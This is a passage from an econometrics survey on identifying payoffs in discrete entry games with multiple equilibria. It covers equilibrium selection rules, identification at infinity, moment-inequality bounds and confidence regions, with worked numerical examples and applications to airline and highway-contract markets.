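If Δ is 0.5, the firms enter every market in which both can make money. If Δ is 0.9, both would profit from entering a further 56% of markets together, but each stays out because it expects the other to. A government that helped firms coordinate would have no effect if Δ is 0.5, but would more than triple the number of active markets if Δ is 0.9.

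If the data contain any entrants, the interaction effect Δ must be positive, because no firm would enter without a positive effect. Every Δ, including 0, fits data with no entrants.

The lower bound on Δ also depends on the assumptions about the shocks. Cooper studies a variant in which both firms face the same shock, a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both can then enter whenever the cost is at most Δ, which has probability Δ rather than Δ². The data identify the product λΔ, so a share of 25% implies only that Δ is at least 0.25.

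Cooper's other example, from a 1983 paper by John Bryant, is more extreme. Several people work on a joint project, and each earns a × (the lowest effort in the group) minus their own effort, where effort is between 0 and 1. If a is above 1, nobody gains by working more or less than the others, so every common level of effort is an equilibrium. The set of equilibria is the same whether a is 2 or 200, so a researcher who sees everyone working at level 0.7 learns only that a is at least 1.

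### Counting entrants

In Jovanovic's example with firms, the researcher has one observed share and two unknowns. In the entry example, payoffs and shocks determine the number of entrants whatever the selection rule, because each contested market has exactly one entrant. Chesher and Rosen, in *Structural modeling of simultaneous discrete choice* (2020), describe such a model as complete for the number of entrants but incomplete for their identity.

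A researcher can therefore pool "firm 1 alone" and "firm 2 alone" into "one entrant" and use an ordinary likelihood for the number. According to de Paula, Bresnahan and Reiss did this in a 1990 study of car dealers, and Steven Berry did it for airlines in 1992. In the entry example, the shares are 25% with no entrant, 68.75% with one and 6.25% with two. Both firms enter when u₁ is above d₁ and u₂ is above d₂, so

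(1 − d₁)/2 × (1 − d₂)/2 = 0.0625, or (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.25.

If the firms are alike, d is 0.5, and the researcher finds the true payoffs without knowing anything about the selection rule. If they may differ, there is only one equation for the two unknowns, and even d₁ = 0 with d₂ = 0.75 satisfies it. The share without entrants does not help because it does not depend on d₁ or d₂.

Covariates can supply the missing equation. Suppose firm 1 earns an extra b in towns with a university, while firm 2 earns the same everywhere. In those towns, 20% of markets have no entrant and 8.75% have two. The share without an entrant is (1 − b)/4, so b is 0.2. The share with two is (1.2 − d₁)(1 − d₂)/4, so (1.2 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.35. Dividing by the earlier equation gives (1.2 − d₁)/(1 − d₁) = 1.4, so d₁ and d₂ are both 0.5. This method requires the university to affect only one firm directly, which economists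 call an exclusion restriction.

Using only the number of entrants discards information, as Chesher and Rosen point out. For example, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0.75 fit the counts. But if d₁ were 0, competition would not hurt firm 1, and it would enter half of all markets. It enters only 40.625%. The two firms' separate entry shares also bound the payoffs, even when the selection rule is unknown.

Pooling works for other games if the researcher knows which outcomes can be equilibria together. For the two restaurants, these are "both" and "neither", so the researcher pools them and learns from how often each restaurant is alone. In Jovanovic's game, pooling these outcomes reveals nothing about Δ, because "both or neither" has probability 1 for every Δ. According to De Paula, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Empirical models of discrete games*, found this problem in a wide class of games.

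The method also requires knowing the signs of the interaction effects in advance, and it assumes that firms play pure strategies. If the two firms in the entry example always played the mixed equilibrium in contested markets, each of the four outcomes would be equally likely there on average. Both firms would then be present in about 7.8% of all markets, and a researcher who believed that contested markets have one entrant would estimate d at 0.44.

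With more than two firms, even pure equilibria can differ in the number of entrants. Suppose a supermarket can survive next to one small grocer but not two, no grocer can survive next to the supermarket, and the grocers do not affect each other. Then the supermarket alone is an equilibrium, and so are the two grocers without it. Whether the number of entrants differs across equilibria can depend on the payoffs the researcher is trying to estimate. In analyzing a model of low- and high-quality motels, Chesher and Rosen give one set of competition effects for which the total number of motels is unique. With these effects, a motel loses more from an extra motel of its own type than from one of the other type.

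### Covariates that settle one player's decision

Tamer proposed a way to identify payoffs that does not require any outcome to be unique across equilibria. The method is to find conditions under which one player's choice does not depend on the other's. The other player then faces a decision like Ann's, with no strategic uncertainty and no selection problem.

Suppose a subsidy x raises firm 1's profit from entering but not firm 2's. In markets where x is above 1.5, firm 1 enters whatever its shock and whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 therefore enters if u₂ is above d₂, which has probability (1 − d₂)/2. It enters 25% of these markets, so d₂ is 0.5. Substituting this into the equation from the markets without a subsidy, (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.25, gives d₁ = 0.5. With a subsidy that affects only firm 2, the researcher could instead find d₁ directly.

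The method also works for Jovanovic's game. If firm 1 receives a subsidy above 1, it always enters, and firm 2 enters if u₂ is above −Δ, which has probability Δ. If firm 2 enters 80% of the subsidized markets, then Δ is 0.8. Since both firms enter 25% of the markets without a subsidy, λ must be about 0.39 in those markets. The researcher therefore learns the selection probability λ as well, without assuming anything about it.

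Tamer's theorem, as de Paula presents it, covers payoffs that are the sum of a linear function of the covariates, an interaction effect and a shock. The shocks must be independent of the covariates and have a known distribution. At least one player needs a covariate that affects its own payoff and does not enter the other player's. This covariate must be able to take values in every part of the number line, whatever the player's other covariates are. No covariate of either player may be an exact linear combination of that player's other covariates. Under these conditions, all the coefficients and both interaction effects are point identified, even if the effects have opposite signs and the game has no pure equilibrium for some shocks.

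Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, apply the same idea to general discrete games and also estimate the selection rule. With many players, the researcher looks for covariate values that determine the decisions of all but one player.

Economists call this strategy identification at infinity. In the entry example a subsidy of 1.5 makes entry certain, because the shocks never fall below −1. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, as applied work usually assumes, the probability of entry approaches 1 as the subsidy grows but never reaches it. The informative observations are those with extreme values, and there are few of them. If 1% of 10,000 markets are informative, an entry rate of 25% estimated from those 100 markets has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which means an error of about 0.09 in d₂. If all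 10,000 were informative, the error would be about 0.009. As the sample grows, the researcher also has to use more extreme values to approach the limit, so the informative fraction shrinks. De Paula cites a 2010 result by Shakeeb Khan and Tamer that estimates of this kind converge more slowly than the usual rate, at which four times as many observations halve the error.

According to the 2003 paper, the error of Tamer's own estimator shrinks at the usual rate. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because with linear payoffs and a known distribution of shocks, ordinary markets are also informative, as the university towns were. Tamer also claimed that the estimator was more efficient than existing ones, but de Paula says that an error in the formula for its variance may invalidate this claim. Tamer corrected the formula in *Corrigendum on Incomplete Bivariate Discrete Response Model with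 Multiple Equilibria* (2004).

In practice, it is hard to find a covariate that varies enough and affects only one player. De Paula takes an example from a study of American airlines by Federico Ciliberto and Tamer, who found that distance strongly reduces Southwest's profit from serving a route and slightly raises that of the traditional carriers. Southwest is unlikely to enter long routes, so the traditional carriers' decisions there are close to what they would be without Southwest. But distance also affects the traditional carriers' profits, so it does not meet the theorem's exclusion condition. To learn how much Southwest's presence reduces those profits, a researcher would also need routes that Southwest is almost sure to serve, and would have to assume that the effect of distance estimated on typical routes holds on the longest and shortest ones.

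A less extreme covariate can still give a useful answer. Suppose the largest subsidy in the data makes firm 1 enter regardless of firm 2 in at least 95% of the markets that receive it, and firm 2 enters 25.5% of all markets with that subsidy. In the remaining 5% at most, firm 2 may have entered because firm 1 stayed out. If this never happened, d₂ is 0.49, and if it happened whenever it could, d₂ is about 0.52. The range widens as firm 1's decision becomes less certain.

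## Selection rules as identifying assumptions

When no covariate determines one player's decision, a researcher can still get a single estimate by assuming an equilibrium selection rule, which completes the model and so gives it a likelihood. But the estimate depends on the rule, and researchers often cannot tell from the data whether the rule is right.

### The entry example under different rules

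Let λ now be the share of contested markets in which firm 1 is the entrant. A fraction d₁d₂/4 of all markets is contested, and for d₁ and d₂ between 0 and 1 the model predicts:

| Outcome | Predicted share of markets |
|---|---|
| No entrant | 1/4 |
| Firm 1 alone | (1 + d₂ − (1 − λ)d₁d₂)/4 |
| Firm 2 alone | (1 + d₁ − λd₁d₂)/4 |
| Both enter | (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)/4 |

These shares sum to 1 for every λ, and the first does not depend on d₁ or d₂, so the data supply two equations. Both firms enter 6.25% of markets, and firm 1 is alone in 34.375%, which gives

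(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.25 and d₂ − (1 − λ)d₁d₂ = 0.375.

If the researcher assumes that firm 1 always wins a contested market, then λ = 1 and the second equation gives d₂ = 0.375. The first equation becomes (1 − d₁) × 0.625 = 0.25, so d₁ = 0.6.

If firm 2 always wins, λ is 0 and the second equation becomes d₂(1 − d₁) = 0.375. Adding this to the first equation gives 1 − d₁ = 0.625, so d₁ = 0.375 and d₂ = 0.6.

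With an even split, the second equation is d₂ − d₁d₂/2 = 0.375. Multiplied out, the first is d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂ = 0.75, and subtracting twice the second from it leaves d₁ − d₂ = 0. The two costs are therefore equal, and d − d²/2 = 0.375 has the solution d = 0.5. (The other solution, 1.5, is outside the range.)

| Firm 1's assumed share of contested markets | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.375 |
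| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11% | 0.4 | 0.583 |
| 0% | 0.375 | 0.6 |

Every row reproduces the observed shares exactly, so all have the same likelihood, however large the sample. A researcher who assumed that firm 1 always wins contested markets would conclude that competition lowers its payoff 1.6 times as much as firm 2's, although the firms are identical. If firm 1 had priority in those markets, it should be the sole entrant more often than firm 2. In the data it is not, so the estimated effect of competition on firm 1 must be larger to account for the shortfall.

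A wrong selection rule does not always distort the payoff estimates. Suppose a coin toss decides each contested market, but the researcher assumes that the firm with the higher u enters. This misidentifies the entrant in half of the contested markets. The estimates are still 0.5 and 0.5, because only each firm's share of contested markets affects the data, and the assumed rule gives the correct share when the firms are alike.

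### Orders of entry

A fixed order of moves is the simplest rule. If firm 1 decides first and firm 2 sees the decision, firm 1 takes every contested market, as in the first row of the table. According to Ciliberto and Tamer's *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (2003), Bresnahan and Reiss assumed that General Motors always enters a market before Ford. Berry's airline study either used data from earlier periods to let incumbents go first or assumed that airlines enter in order of profitability, on the argument that firms with the most to gain will enter first. Ciliberto and Tamer object that the most profitable firms need not enter first. Researchers can at least check incumbency in past records.

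In their study of couples, Bjorn and Vuong assumed that the equilibrium is selected at random and estimated the selection probability along with the payoffs. In the entry example, this would add a third unknown, λ, to two equations. According to Borkovsky and colleagues, Andrew Sweeting assumed in 2009 that the selection probability does not depend on anything else in the model. This rules out, for example, a firm winning contested markets more often near its headquarters.

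### The largest and smallest equilibrium

Actions are complementary when one player's action raises the others' gain from acting. Such games always have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, which are easy to find. Suppose three banks consider joining a payment network. Each gains 1 for every other member, and joining costs them 0.5, 0.8 and 2.5. If all three join, the third bank loses 0.5 and leaves. The other two then gain 0.5 and 0.2 and stay, so the largest equilibrium has two members. No bank gains by joining alone, so the smallest equilibrium has no members.

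Both members of the two-bank network prefer it to having no network, and the third bank earns 0 either way. In such games the largest equilibrium is the best for everyone and the smallest is the worst. In a 2006 study of banks' adoption of an electronic payment system, Daniel Ackerberg and Gautam Gowrisankaran allowed only these two equilibria, each with some probability, according to de Paula. Their rule adds few unknowns and lets markets get stuck without the system, but it assumes that no market settles on an equilibrium in between.

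Jia's 2008 study of discount chains assumed that one of the extreme equilibria occurs. Much of the appeal is that the researcher need not compute the others. The actions of two competing chains are complementary if we count staying out, rather than entering, as the second chain's action, because the first gains more from entering the more often the second stays out. In the entry example, the two extremes are then "firm 1 in, firm 2 out" and the reverse, so choosing an extreme equilibrium favors one of the firms as much as a fixed order does.

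### Rules that compare payoffs

Other rules select an equilibrium by the players' payoffs. One common rule excludes equilibria that are Pareto dominated, meaning that another equilibrium is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. Players who can talk, or who meet often, have a reason to abandon such an equilibrium. De Paula notes that work on household decisions supports this view for couples. In the entry example, the rule excludes the mixed equilibrium, in which both firms earn 0 on average, but does not determine which firm enters.

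The rule of highest joint profit selects an equilibrium. In the market with u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0.4, firm 2 enters because 0.4 is more than 0.3. The usual argument for this rule is that firms that meet repeatedly can collude without an explicit agreement.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued in 1988 for risk dominance. In a game with two players and two actions each, this rule selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. If firm 1 is the entrant in the same market, it would lose 0.3 by leaving and firm 2 would lose 0.1 by entering, so the product is 0.03. If firm 2 is the entrant, the losses are 0.4 and 0.2 and the product is 0.08, so this rule also selects firm 2 as the entrant. The two rules always agree in the entry example when competition lowers both firms' profits by the same amount.

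Selection rules can disagree in Jovanovic's game, where firms profit only if both enter. Suppose the firms earn u₁ = −0.5 and u₂ = −0.4 from entering alone, and each earns Δ = 0.6 more if the other also enters. If both enter, they earn 0.1 and 0.2 rather than zero, so joint profit and Pareto dominance both favor entry. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the firms' losses from deviating alone. That product is 0.02 when both enter and 0.2 when neither does, so under risk dominance both stay out.

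The estimate of Δ depends on the selection rule. If both firms enter in a quarter of all markets, selecting the equilibrium with the highest joint profit gives the lower bound found earlier, Δ = 0.5. Under risk dominance, both enter only if u₁ + u₂ is above −Δ, which holds in half of the markets where both could profit, so Δ²/2 = 0.25 and Δ is about 0.71.

*Identification of Discrete Choice Models for Bundles and Binary Games* discusses another selection rule, for games that have a potential. A potential is a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly what a player gains whenever that player alone switches. The rule selects the combination of actions that maximizes the potential, and the paper cites theoretical and experimental support for it. In Jovanovic's game, the potential is 0 if neither firm enters and u₁ + u₂ + Δ if both do, so the rule coincides with risk dominance.

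### Estimating the rule

Bajari and colleagues treat equilibrium selection as an empirical question. They list features that might make an equilibrium more likely, such as whether it is in pure strategies or maximizes joint profit, and give each feature a weight. An equilibrium with total weight w then occurs with probability

eʷ / (sum of eʷ over all equilibria of the game).

A weight of zero means the feature doesn't matter. The researcher estimates the weights together with the payoffs, and the earlier rules are special cases with very large weights.

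Counting shows why this needs extra assumptions. In a game with two players and two actions, fix the payoff of one action at zero. At given values of the covariates, four payoffs remain unknown, but the four outcome shares supply only three independent numbers. Even a known selection rule would not be enough. (The entry example does better because it assumes that a lone entrant earns zero on average.)

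One solution uses exclusion restrictions. Suppose each player has a covariate with K possible values that affects only that player's payoffs. There are K² combinations of values and 3K² independent shares, but only 4K unknown payoffs. With K = 2, there are 12 equations for 8 payoffs, which leaves room for up to four selection weights. Selection may depend on the covariates only through the payoffs, and the rule must have few parameters. Otherwise, each new covariate value would add unknowns as well as equations.

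In the previous section's example, the numbers of entrants in university towns and elsewhere identified both competition costs as 0.5 without a selection rule. These costs imply that firm 1 is the only possible entrant in 31.25% of ordinary markets. Firm 1 actually enters alone in 34.375% of them, and the difference of 3.125 percentage points means that it gets half of the contested markets.

The university towns can also be used to detect a wrong selection rule. A researcher who assumes that firm 1 always wins and estimates d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.375 from ordinary towns would predict that both firms enter 9.375% of university towns, while the true share is 8.75%. But even if all the other quantities were known exactly, the gap would reach two standard errors only with about 8,000 university towns.

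In their second solution, Bajari and colleagues start from payoffs identified at infinity, as in the previous section. They then look at markets where the observed part of the payoffs is so large that the shocks hardly matter. There the researcher knows the payoffs and can compute all the equilibria, so only the selection rule is unknown.

Two players each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose left, both choose right, or each tosses a coin. If the players mismatch in 10% of games, they must be tossing coins in 20%, because coin tosses mismatch half the time. If both choose left in 50% of games, coin tosses account for 5 of those percentage points, so they play the left equilibrium in 45% of games and the right one in the remaining 35%.

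Bajari and colleagues assume that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change the selection rule, so that the rule carries over to ordinary markets. This assumption would fail if firms coordinated better when more money was at stake. The approach also requires fewer equilibria than possible outcomes, which holds in any game with two players and two actions each but can fail in larger games.

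De Paula notes that these results give necessary but not sufficient conditions for identifying the selection rule, because having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. If the covariate had no effect on payoffs, for example, the additional equations would merely repeat the others. He also warns that the probability of selecting an equilibrium may depend on everything the players see, so a simple formula for it could easily be wrong, and the error would likely bias the payoff estimates. According to Borkovsky and colleagues, Grieco reduced this risk by leaving the form of the rule unspecified.

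### Which equilibrium highway contractors play

Bajari and colleagues apply their method to 414 paving contracts that California awarded in 1999 and 2000. They model whether each of the four largest firms bids, taking the smaller firms' decisions as given. They use the bids to estimate what each firm would earn against any set of rivals. They then need the entry decisions only to estimate the firms' costs of preparing a bid, the scale of profits and the selection weights. This makes the results more credible than if they had to estimate all the payoffs from those decisions as well.

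The computation is demanding, because finding all the equilibria of a game with five players and two actions could take 20 minutes. The researchers therefore drew a set of payoff tables once, solved each game once, and changed only the weights on these games as they tried different parameters. They obtained these estimates:

| Feature of the equilibrium | Estimated weight | 95% interval | Odds multiplied by about |
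|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes joint profit | 6.44 | 5.62 to 7.51 | 620 |
| Highest Nash product among pure equilibria | 4.41 | 2.97 to 6.48 | 83 |
| Pure strategies | −1.35 | −2.49 to 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Pareto dominated | −5.38 | −6.72 to −4.10 | 0.005 |

The Nash product multiplies the players' payoffs, and Bajari and colleagues use it to measure how much players would lose by leaving an equilibrium. They interpret the large weight on joint profit as a sign of tacit collusion.

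Bajari and colleagues also report in their published abstract that an equilibrium is more likely if it uses mixed strategies. The evidence for this is weaker because the interval includes zero, and the finding applies only when other features are equal. A pure equilibrium with the highest Nash product has a combined weight of about 3.06, which makes it about 21 times as likely as a mixed equilibrium with none of the listed features.

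### Testing rules on airline routes

In a 2003 draft, Ciliberto and Tamer tested two selection rules on 766 routes between forty major US airports. The players were American, Delta, Southwest, any other large carrier, and any small low-cost carrier. They first estimated ranges for the payoffs without assuming a rule. At their best estimates, 68% of the routes had several equilibria. They then estimated the payoffs twice more, first assuming that airlines play the equilibrium that includes the most profitable firm, and then assuming that they play the one with the largest total profit.

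| | No rule | Most profitable firm | Largest total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between predicted and observed shares | 58.4 | 233.6 | 259.3 |
| Markets predicted correctly | 28.1% | 21.1% | 22.2% |

If a rule is true, its estimates should fall within the ranges found without a rule. Under the rule favoring the most profitable firm, only 3 of the 20 estimated effects of one carrier on another do. Delta's effect on American, for example, was −0.03, while the range without a rule was 1.56 to 2.31. Under the rule favoring the largest total profit, 12 of the 20 estimates fall within their ranges, and many of the others are close. Ciliberto and Tamer rejected the first rule but not the second, which they recommended as a benchmark for policy analysis. In an abstract with the same title, Tamer and Ciliberto (2004) called the second rule "consistent with the data and the model".

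This is weak support. A model without a rule will always fit at least as well, and the second row of the table makes its fit look better still by counting any of several predicted equilibria as correct. But the distance rises more than fourfold under the largest-profit rule and is larger than under the rejected rule. The draft does not formally test whether that increase could be due to chance. It also tests both rules on the assumption that the airlines' shocks are independent, although it finds that a model with correlated shocks fits better. The abstract of the published version, Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), does not mention the test, and the method there allows a different rule in every market.

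### Is selection predictable?

Myerson argues against general rules because anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can make them all expect it and therefore play it. In the game of choosing the same side, the two pure equilibria differ only in their names, so payoffs give no basis for choosing between them. A researcher can estimate how often each occurs in one population but has no reason to expect the same frequencies elsewhere.

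When equilibria differ in what the players earn, some do seem more likely than others, as in the California estimates. Those estimates come from four firms that faced one another repeatedly in a single industry, where one would most expect the profitable equilibrium to prevail. Strangers may behave differently, and Pareto dominance and risk dominance can select opposite outcomes when entering alone is costly.

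Laboratory experiments cast doubt on another common assumption, that players use pure strategies. Bajari and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Levin and Smith on entry into auctions, which favored the mixed equilibrium over the pure ones. Levin and Smith argue that a pure equilibrium requires potential bidders to coordinate on who will bid. With four firms there are 16 possible sets of bidders, and the law forbids contractors to discuss their plans. Other experiments that Bajari and colleagues cite suggest that apparent mixing may come from players who are still learning. Borkovsky and colleagues propose modeling that learning directly, so that the selection rule would follow from assumptions about how firms adapt.

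If Myerson is right and custom varies from place to place, applying one rule everywhere produces false differences in payoffs. Suppose firm 1 takes every contested market in the north and firm 2 takes every one in the south, while competition lowers each firm's payoff by 0.5 in both regions. A researcher who assumed an even split of contested markets would estimate that competition lowers firm 1's payoff by about 0.36 and firm 2's by about 0.61 in the north, and the reverse in the south. Pooling two regions of equal size would give the right answer, but only because the customs cancel out. The researcher could instead estimate a separate rule for each region, but would then need a covariate like the university in both.

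## Bounding payoffs with moment inequalities

A researcher can bound how often each outcome occurs without assuming a selection rule. An outcome must occur wherever it is the only equilibrium, so the share of markets where this holds is a lower bound on its probability. It can occur only where it is an equilibrium, so the share of markets where it is one is an upper bound. Payoffs that imply bounds excluding the observed share cannot be the true payoffs. Each bound gives a moment inequality, which is a condition that some average must be at least zero at the true payoffs. Here the averages are the observed share minus the lower bound and the upper bound minus the observed share.

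### The identified set of the entry example

In the entry example, firm 1 alone is an equilibrium when u₁ is above 0 and u₂ is below d₂, which has probability (1 + d₂)/4. A fraction d₁d₂/4 of all markets is contested, so firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium in the remaining (1 + d₂ − d₁d₂)/4. The same reasoning applies to firm 2. Since each firm is alone in 34.375% of markets, the true payoffs must satisfy

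(1 + d₂ − d₁d₂)/4 ≤ 0.34375 ≤ (1 + d₂)/4 and
(1 + d₁ − d₁d₂)/4 ≤ 0.34375 ≤ (1 + d₁)/4.

When either of the other two outcomes is an equilibrium, it is the only one, so its lower and upper bounds are equal. The share of markets with no entrant is 25% for all payoffs, and the share with both firms again gives (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.25.

The upper bounds imply that d₁ and d₂ are both at least 0.375. The lower bounds add nothing, because the four shares sum to one and firm 1 is alone least often when firm 2 is alone most often. If d₁ is 0.375, the equation gives d₂ = 0.6, and the reverse holds at the other end. The identified set is the curve between these two points:

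| d₁ | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₂ | 0.6 | 0.583 | 0.545 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.375 |

The end points are the previous section's estimates under the assumption that one firm wins every contested market. Any other selection rule gives a point between them.

The curve shows that competition lowers each firm's payoff by at least 0.375 and that the average of d₁ and d₂ lies between 0.4875 and 0.5. It doesn't show which firm loses more. They may lose equally, or either may lose up to 1.6 times as much as the other. The researcher also needs the bounds on all four outcomes. The inequalities for a single entrant alone would allow d₁ and d₂ both to be 0.9, although both firms would then enter only 0.25% of markets.

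These bounds assume pure strategies. As de Paula notes, Steven Berry and Tamer extended them to mixed strategies in 2006. Allowing mixed strategies doesn't change the curve in the entry example, because firms that randomized in a contested market would sometimes both stay out, leaving more than 25% of markets with no entrant.

In *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification*, Kaido, Molinari and Stoye (2019) analyze a similar game in which the shocks lie between 0 and 1, so entering alone is always profitable. If firm 1 entering alone, firm 2 entering alone and both firms entering are equally common, each competition cost lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and the identified set is again a curve. The set is sharp because the bounds use all the information in that game, but in larger games they may not.

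### Competition between airlines

Counting entrants can fail with more than two firms, but the bounds still hold. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) used them to estimate how U.S. airlines affect one another's profits.

Their data come from US Department of Transportation records of the origins and destinations of airline tickets. A market is a pair of airports, regardless of direction or stops, so an airline can serve it through a third airport. The players include American, Delta, United, Southwest and low-cost carriers. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, count eight covariates that describe the market and two that vary by airline. The market covariates include market size, income per head, income growth and whether a law restricting flights from Dallas Love Field applied. The airline covariates are the airline's presence in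 the market and a proxy for its costs.

The bounds have no simple formula in a game like this, so the researcher simulates them:

1. Choose payoffs and covariate values, and draw the shocks many times.
2. For each draw, check every possible set of entrants. It is an equilibrium if no entrant loses money and no absent airline would profit by entering.
3. Count a set of entrants toward its upper bound whenever it is an equilibrium, and toward its lower bound only when it is the sole one.
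4. Measure how far the observed shares lie outside the bounds, and repeat for other payoffs.

Suppose a researcher tries d₁ = d₂ = 0.3 in the entry example. Each firm should then be alone in 30.25% to 32.5% of markets, and the observed share for each is 1.875 percentage points above the upper bound. Both firms should be present together in 12.25% of markets, which is 6 points above the observed share. The squared distances sum to about 0.0043, whereas the sum is zero at any point on the curve.

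Six firms have 64 possible sets of entrants, which gives 128 bounds at each value of the covariates. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) develops methods for such cases, where the number of inequalities can be large relative to the sample. The share of routes with each set of entrants is also hard to estimate, because few routes have the same covariates. Ciliberto and Tamer grouped covariate values into cells. Canen and Song count sixteen covariates for the four main airlines, since each airline's decision also depends on its rivals' covariates. Splitting each covariate into high and low would give 65,536 cells. Coarser cells contain more routes but discard some of the variation that could narrow the identified set.

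Ciliberto and Tamer found that large airlines affect their rivals' profits differently from low-cost carriers and Southwest, and that an airline's effect increases with its presence at the airport. Their estimates are ranges and, like d₁ and d₂, are measured on a scale set by the assumed distribution of the shocks, not in dollars.

A model with identical competition effects would have ruled out these differences. In the entry example, assuming d₁ = d₂ reduces the curve to the single point 0.5. The researcher would get this estimate and a perfect fit even if the true costs were 0.4 and 0.583.

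Covariates that affect airlines differently help to narrow the ranges. Southwest, for example, rarely finds long routes attractive, so few long routes have equilibria that differ in whether Southwest enters. Suppose distance lowered firm 2's payoff in the entry example by 0.8. Firm 2 could then profit alone on only 10% of long routes, and the contested share would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on firm 1's entry would shrink by the same amount.

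It can be hard to tell from entry shares alone how strongly firms compete. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) uses 7,882 airline markets from 2010 and divides the carriers into low-cost airlines and all others. Both types serve 16% of markets, the other carriers alone serve 61%, low-cost airlines alone serve 7%, and neither type serves 15%. If the two types' decisions were independent, both would serve about 18%. The small shortfall could mean that competition is weak, or that it is strong but the same routes attract both types.

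### Comparing the action taken with an alternative

Checking every combination of actions is often impossible. If ten banks each choose to install between 0 and 20 cash machines, there are about 17 trillion combinations. Ariel Pakes, Jack Porter, Kate Ho and Joy Ishii published a method in 2015 that doesn't require finding equilibria. It relies only on the condition that the action a player took does at least as well, on average, as a specified alternative.

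Suppose a researcher wants to know what a cash machine costs a bank per year, and has estimated from customer data how much revenue each bank would earn with more or fewer machines. On average, a bank's last machine brings in $30,000 a year and one more would bring in $22,000. If banks choose well, the last machine was worth its cost and another would not have been, so the cost is between $22,000 and $30,000.

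The researcher calculates these revenues holding fixed the number of machines each rival installed. The inequalities hold even though other numbers might also have been an equilibrium, because a bank's choice must be a best response in whichever equilibrium occurred. Comparing that choice with more alternatives, such as installing two fewer machines, gives more inequalities.

The method needs assumptions about why individual choices might violate the inequalities, though it does not need a distribution for the shocks. One reason is error in banks' revenue forecasts and in researchers' measurements of revenue. A bank that expected $25,000 from a machine might earn $19,000 or $31,000. These errors cancel in a large sample if they average zero given what the banks knew when they chose. The researcher can therefore average over banks in large towns, but not over banks whose machines turned out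 to be profitable, since these banks were often lucky.

Costs that the banks know and the researcher does not see are harder to deal with. Suppose half of the banks in small towns pay $20,000 per machine and half pay $40,000. A bank's first machine earns $35,000, its second $25,000 and its third $15,000, so the low-cost banks install two machines and the high-cost banks install none. Another machine would earn $15,000 at a low-cost bank and $35,000 at a high-cost bank, so the average cost is at least $25,000, which is correct. But only the low-cost banks have a machine to remove. Their last one earns $25,000, so a researcher who ignores the difference in costs concludes that the average cost is at most $25,000. Combining the two bounds, the researcher would put the average cost at exactly $25,000, when it is $30,000.

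The mistake is to overlook that having a machine at all is a sign of low costs. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* explains that the best-response condition alone doesn't yield inequalities in observed variables and payoff parameters, and that Pakes and his co-authors require instrumental variables to solve this. An instrument here is something that affects how many machines banks install but is unrelated to their hidden costs.

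City size could be one. Suppose that in large cities the first four machines earn $60,000, $45,000, $25,000 and $15,000, and that the same two types of bank operate there. The cheaper banks install three machines and the others two, so every bank has a machine it could remove. The last machine earns $25,000 for the cheaper banks and $45,000 for the others, so the average cost is at most $35,000. Combined with the lower bound from small towns, this gives a range of $25,000 to $35,000, which contains the true average. This reasoning fails if machines cost more in large cities, for example because of higher rent.

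Researchers have also used the method outside banking. Kaido and colleagues list studies that apply the statistical procedure from the 2011 version of the paper, including work on the spread of Walmart stores, the variety of home computers and the choice of hospitals.

### Choosing between the approaches

Outcome-probability bounds and best-response inequalities both avoid selection rules, but they require different information. To use the bounds, a researcher must specify how the shocks are distributed and what the firms know, and must be able to find the equilibria, but then needs only data on who entered. Best-response inequalities require an estimate of what each alternative would have earned, and instruments if firms know something about their payoffs that the researcher doesn't.

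The entry example has no profit data, so best-response inequalities provide very little information there. Firm 1's average payoff must be at least zero in the markets it enters. It meets a rival in about 15% of these markets, so its average u₁ across all of them must be at least 0.15d₁. The researcher doesn't see u₁ and knows only that firms tend to enter where it is high. Even if the researcher also knows that u₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, this inequality implies only that d₁ is at most about 3.9, whereas the outcome bounds place it between 0.375 and 0.6.

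With good revenue data, best-response inequalities can be the better choice. According to de Paula, the approach covers both games in which players share the same uncertainty and games with private information. It treats a bank's wrong guess about its rival's machines as a forecasting error, so the researcher need not decide whether the banks saw each other's costs. *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization* describes this as building on credible assumptions about optimizing behavior while avoiding strong assumptions about modeling and measurement. But the inequalities use only part of what equilibrium implies, so the resulting set may be wider than necessary.

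### Confidence regions

So far the shares have been exact, but a real sample has sampling error, which affects an identified set differently from a single estimate. In the entry example, the model implies that exactly 25% of markets have no entrant, but a sample of 1,000 markets might have 24% or 26%, which no payoffs fit exactly. A researcher who put the sample shares into the formulas would almost always find an empty set, even though the model is true.

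A confidence region avoids this by allowing for sampling error. For each candidate pair of costs, the researcher computes the bounds and tests whether sampling error could plausibly explain any violations. The region contains every pair that passes. If both firms enter 6.25% of 1,000 sampled markets, the 95% range for that share is about 4.75% to 7.75%. If the firms are alike, d could then be anything from about 0.44 to 0.56. With 100,000 markets, the range for d narrows to 0.494 to 0.506. As the sample grows, the region shrinks toward the curve.

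How much a bound affects the test depends on the candidate values of d₁ and d₂. At d₁ = d₂ = 0.5, the observed share for firm 1 alone is about 3 percentage points from both of its bounds, so in a large sample they hardly matter. At d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.375, the share is exactly at its upper bound, and even a small sampling error could push the estimated share above it. Kaido and colleagues note that such methods generally have to recompute the rejection threshold at every candidate, which takes a lot of computing.

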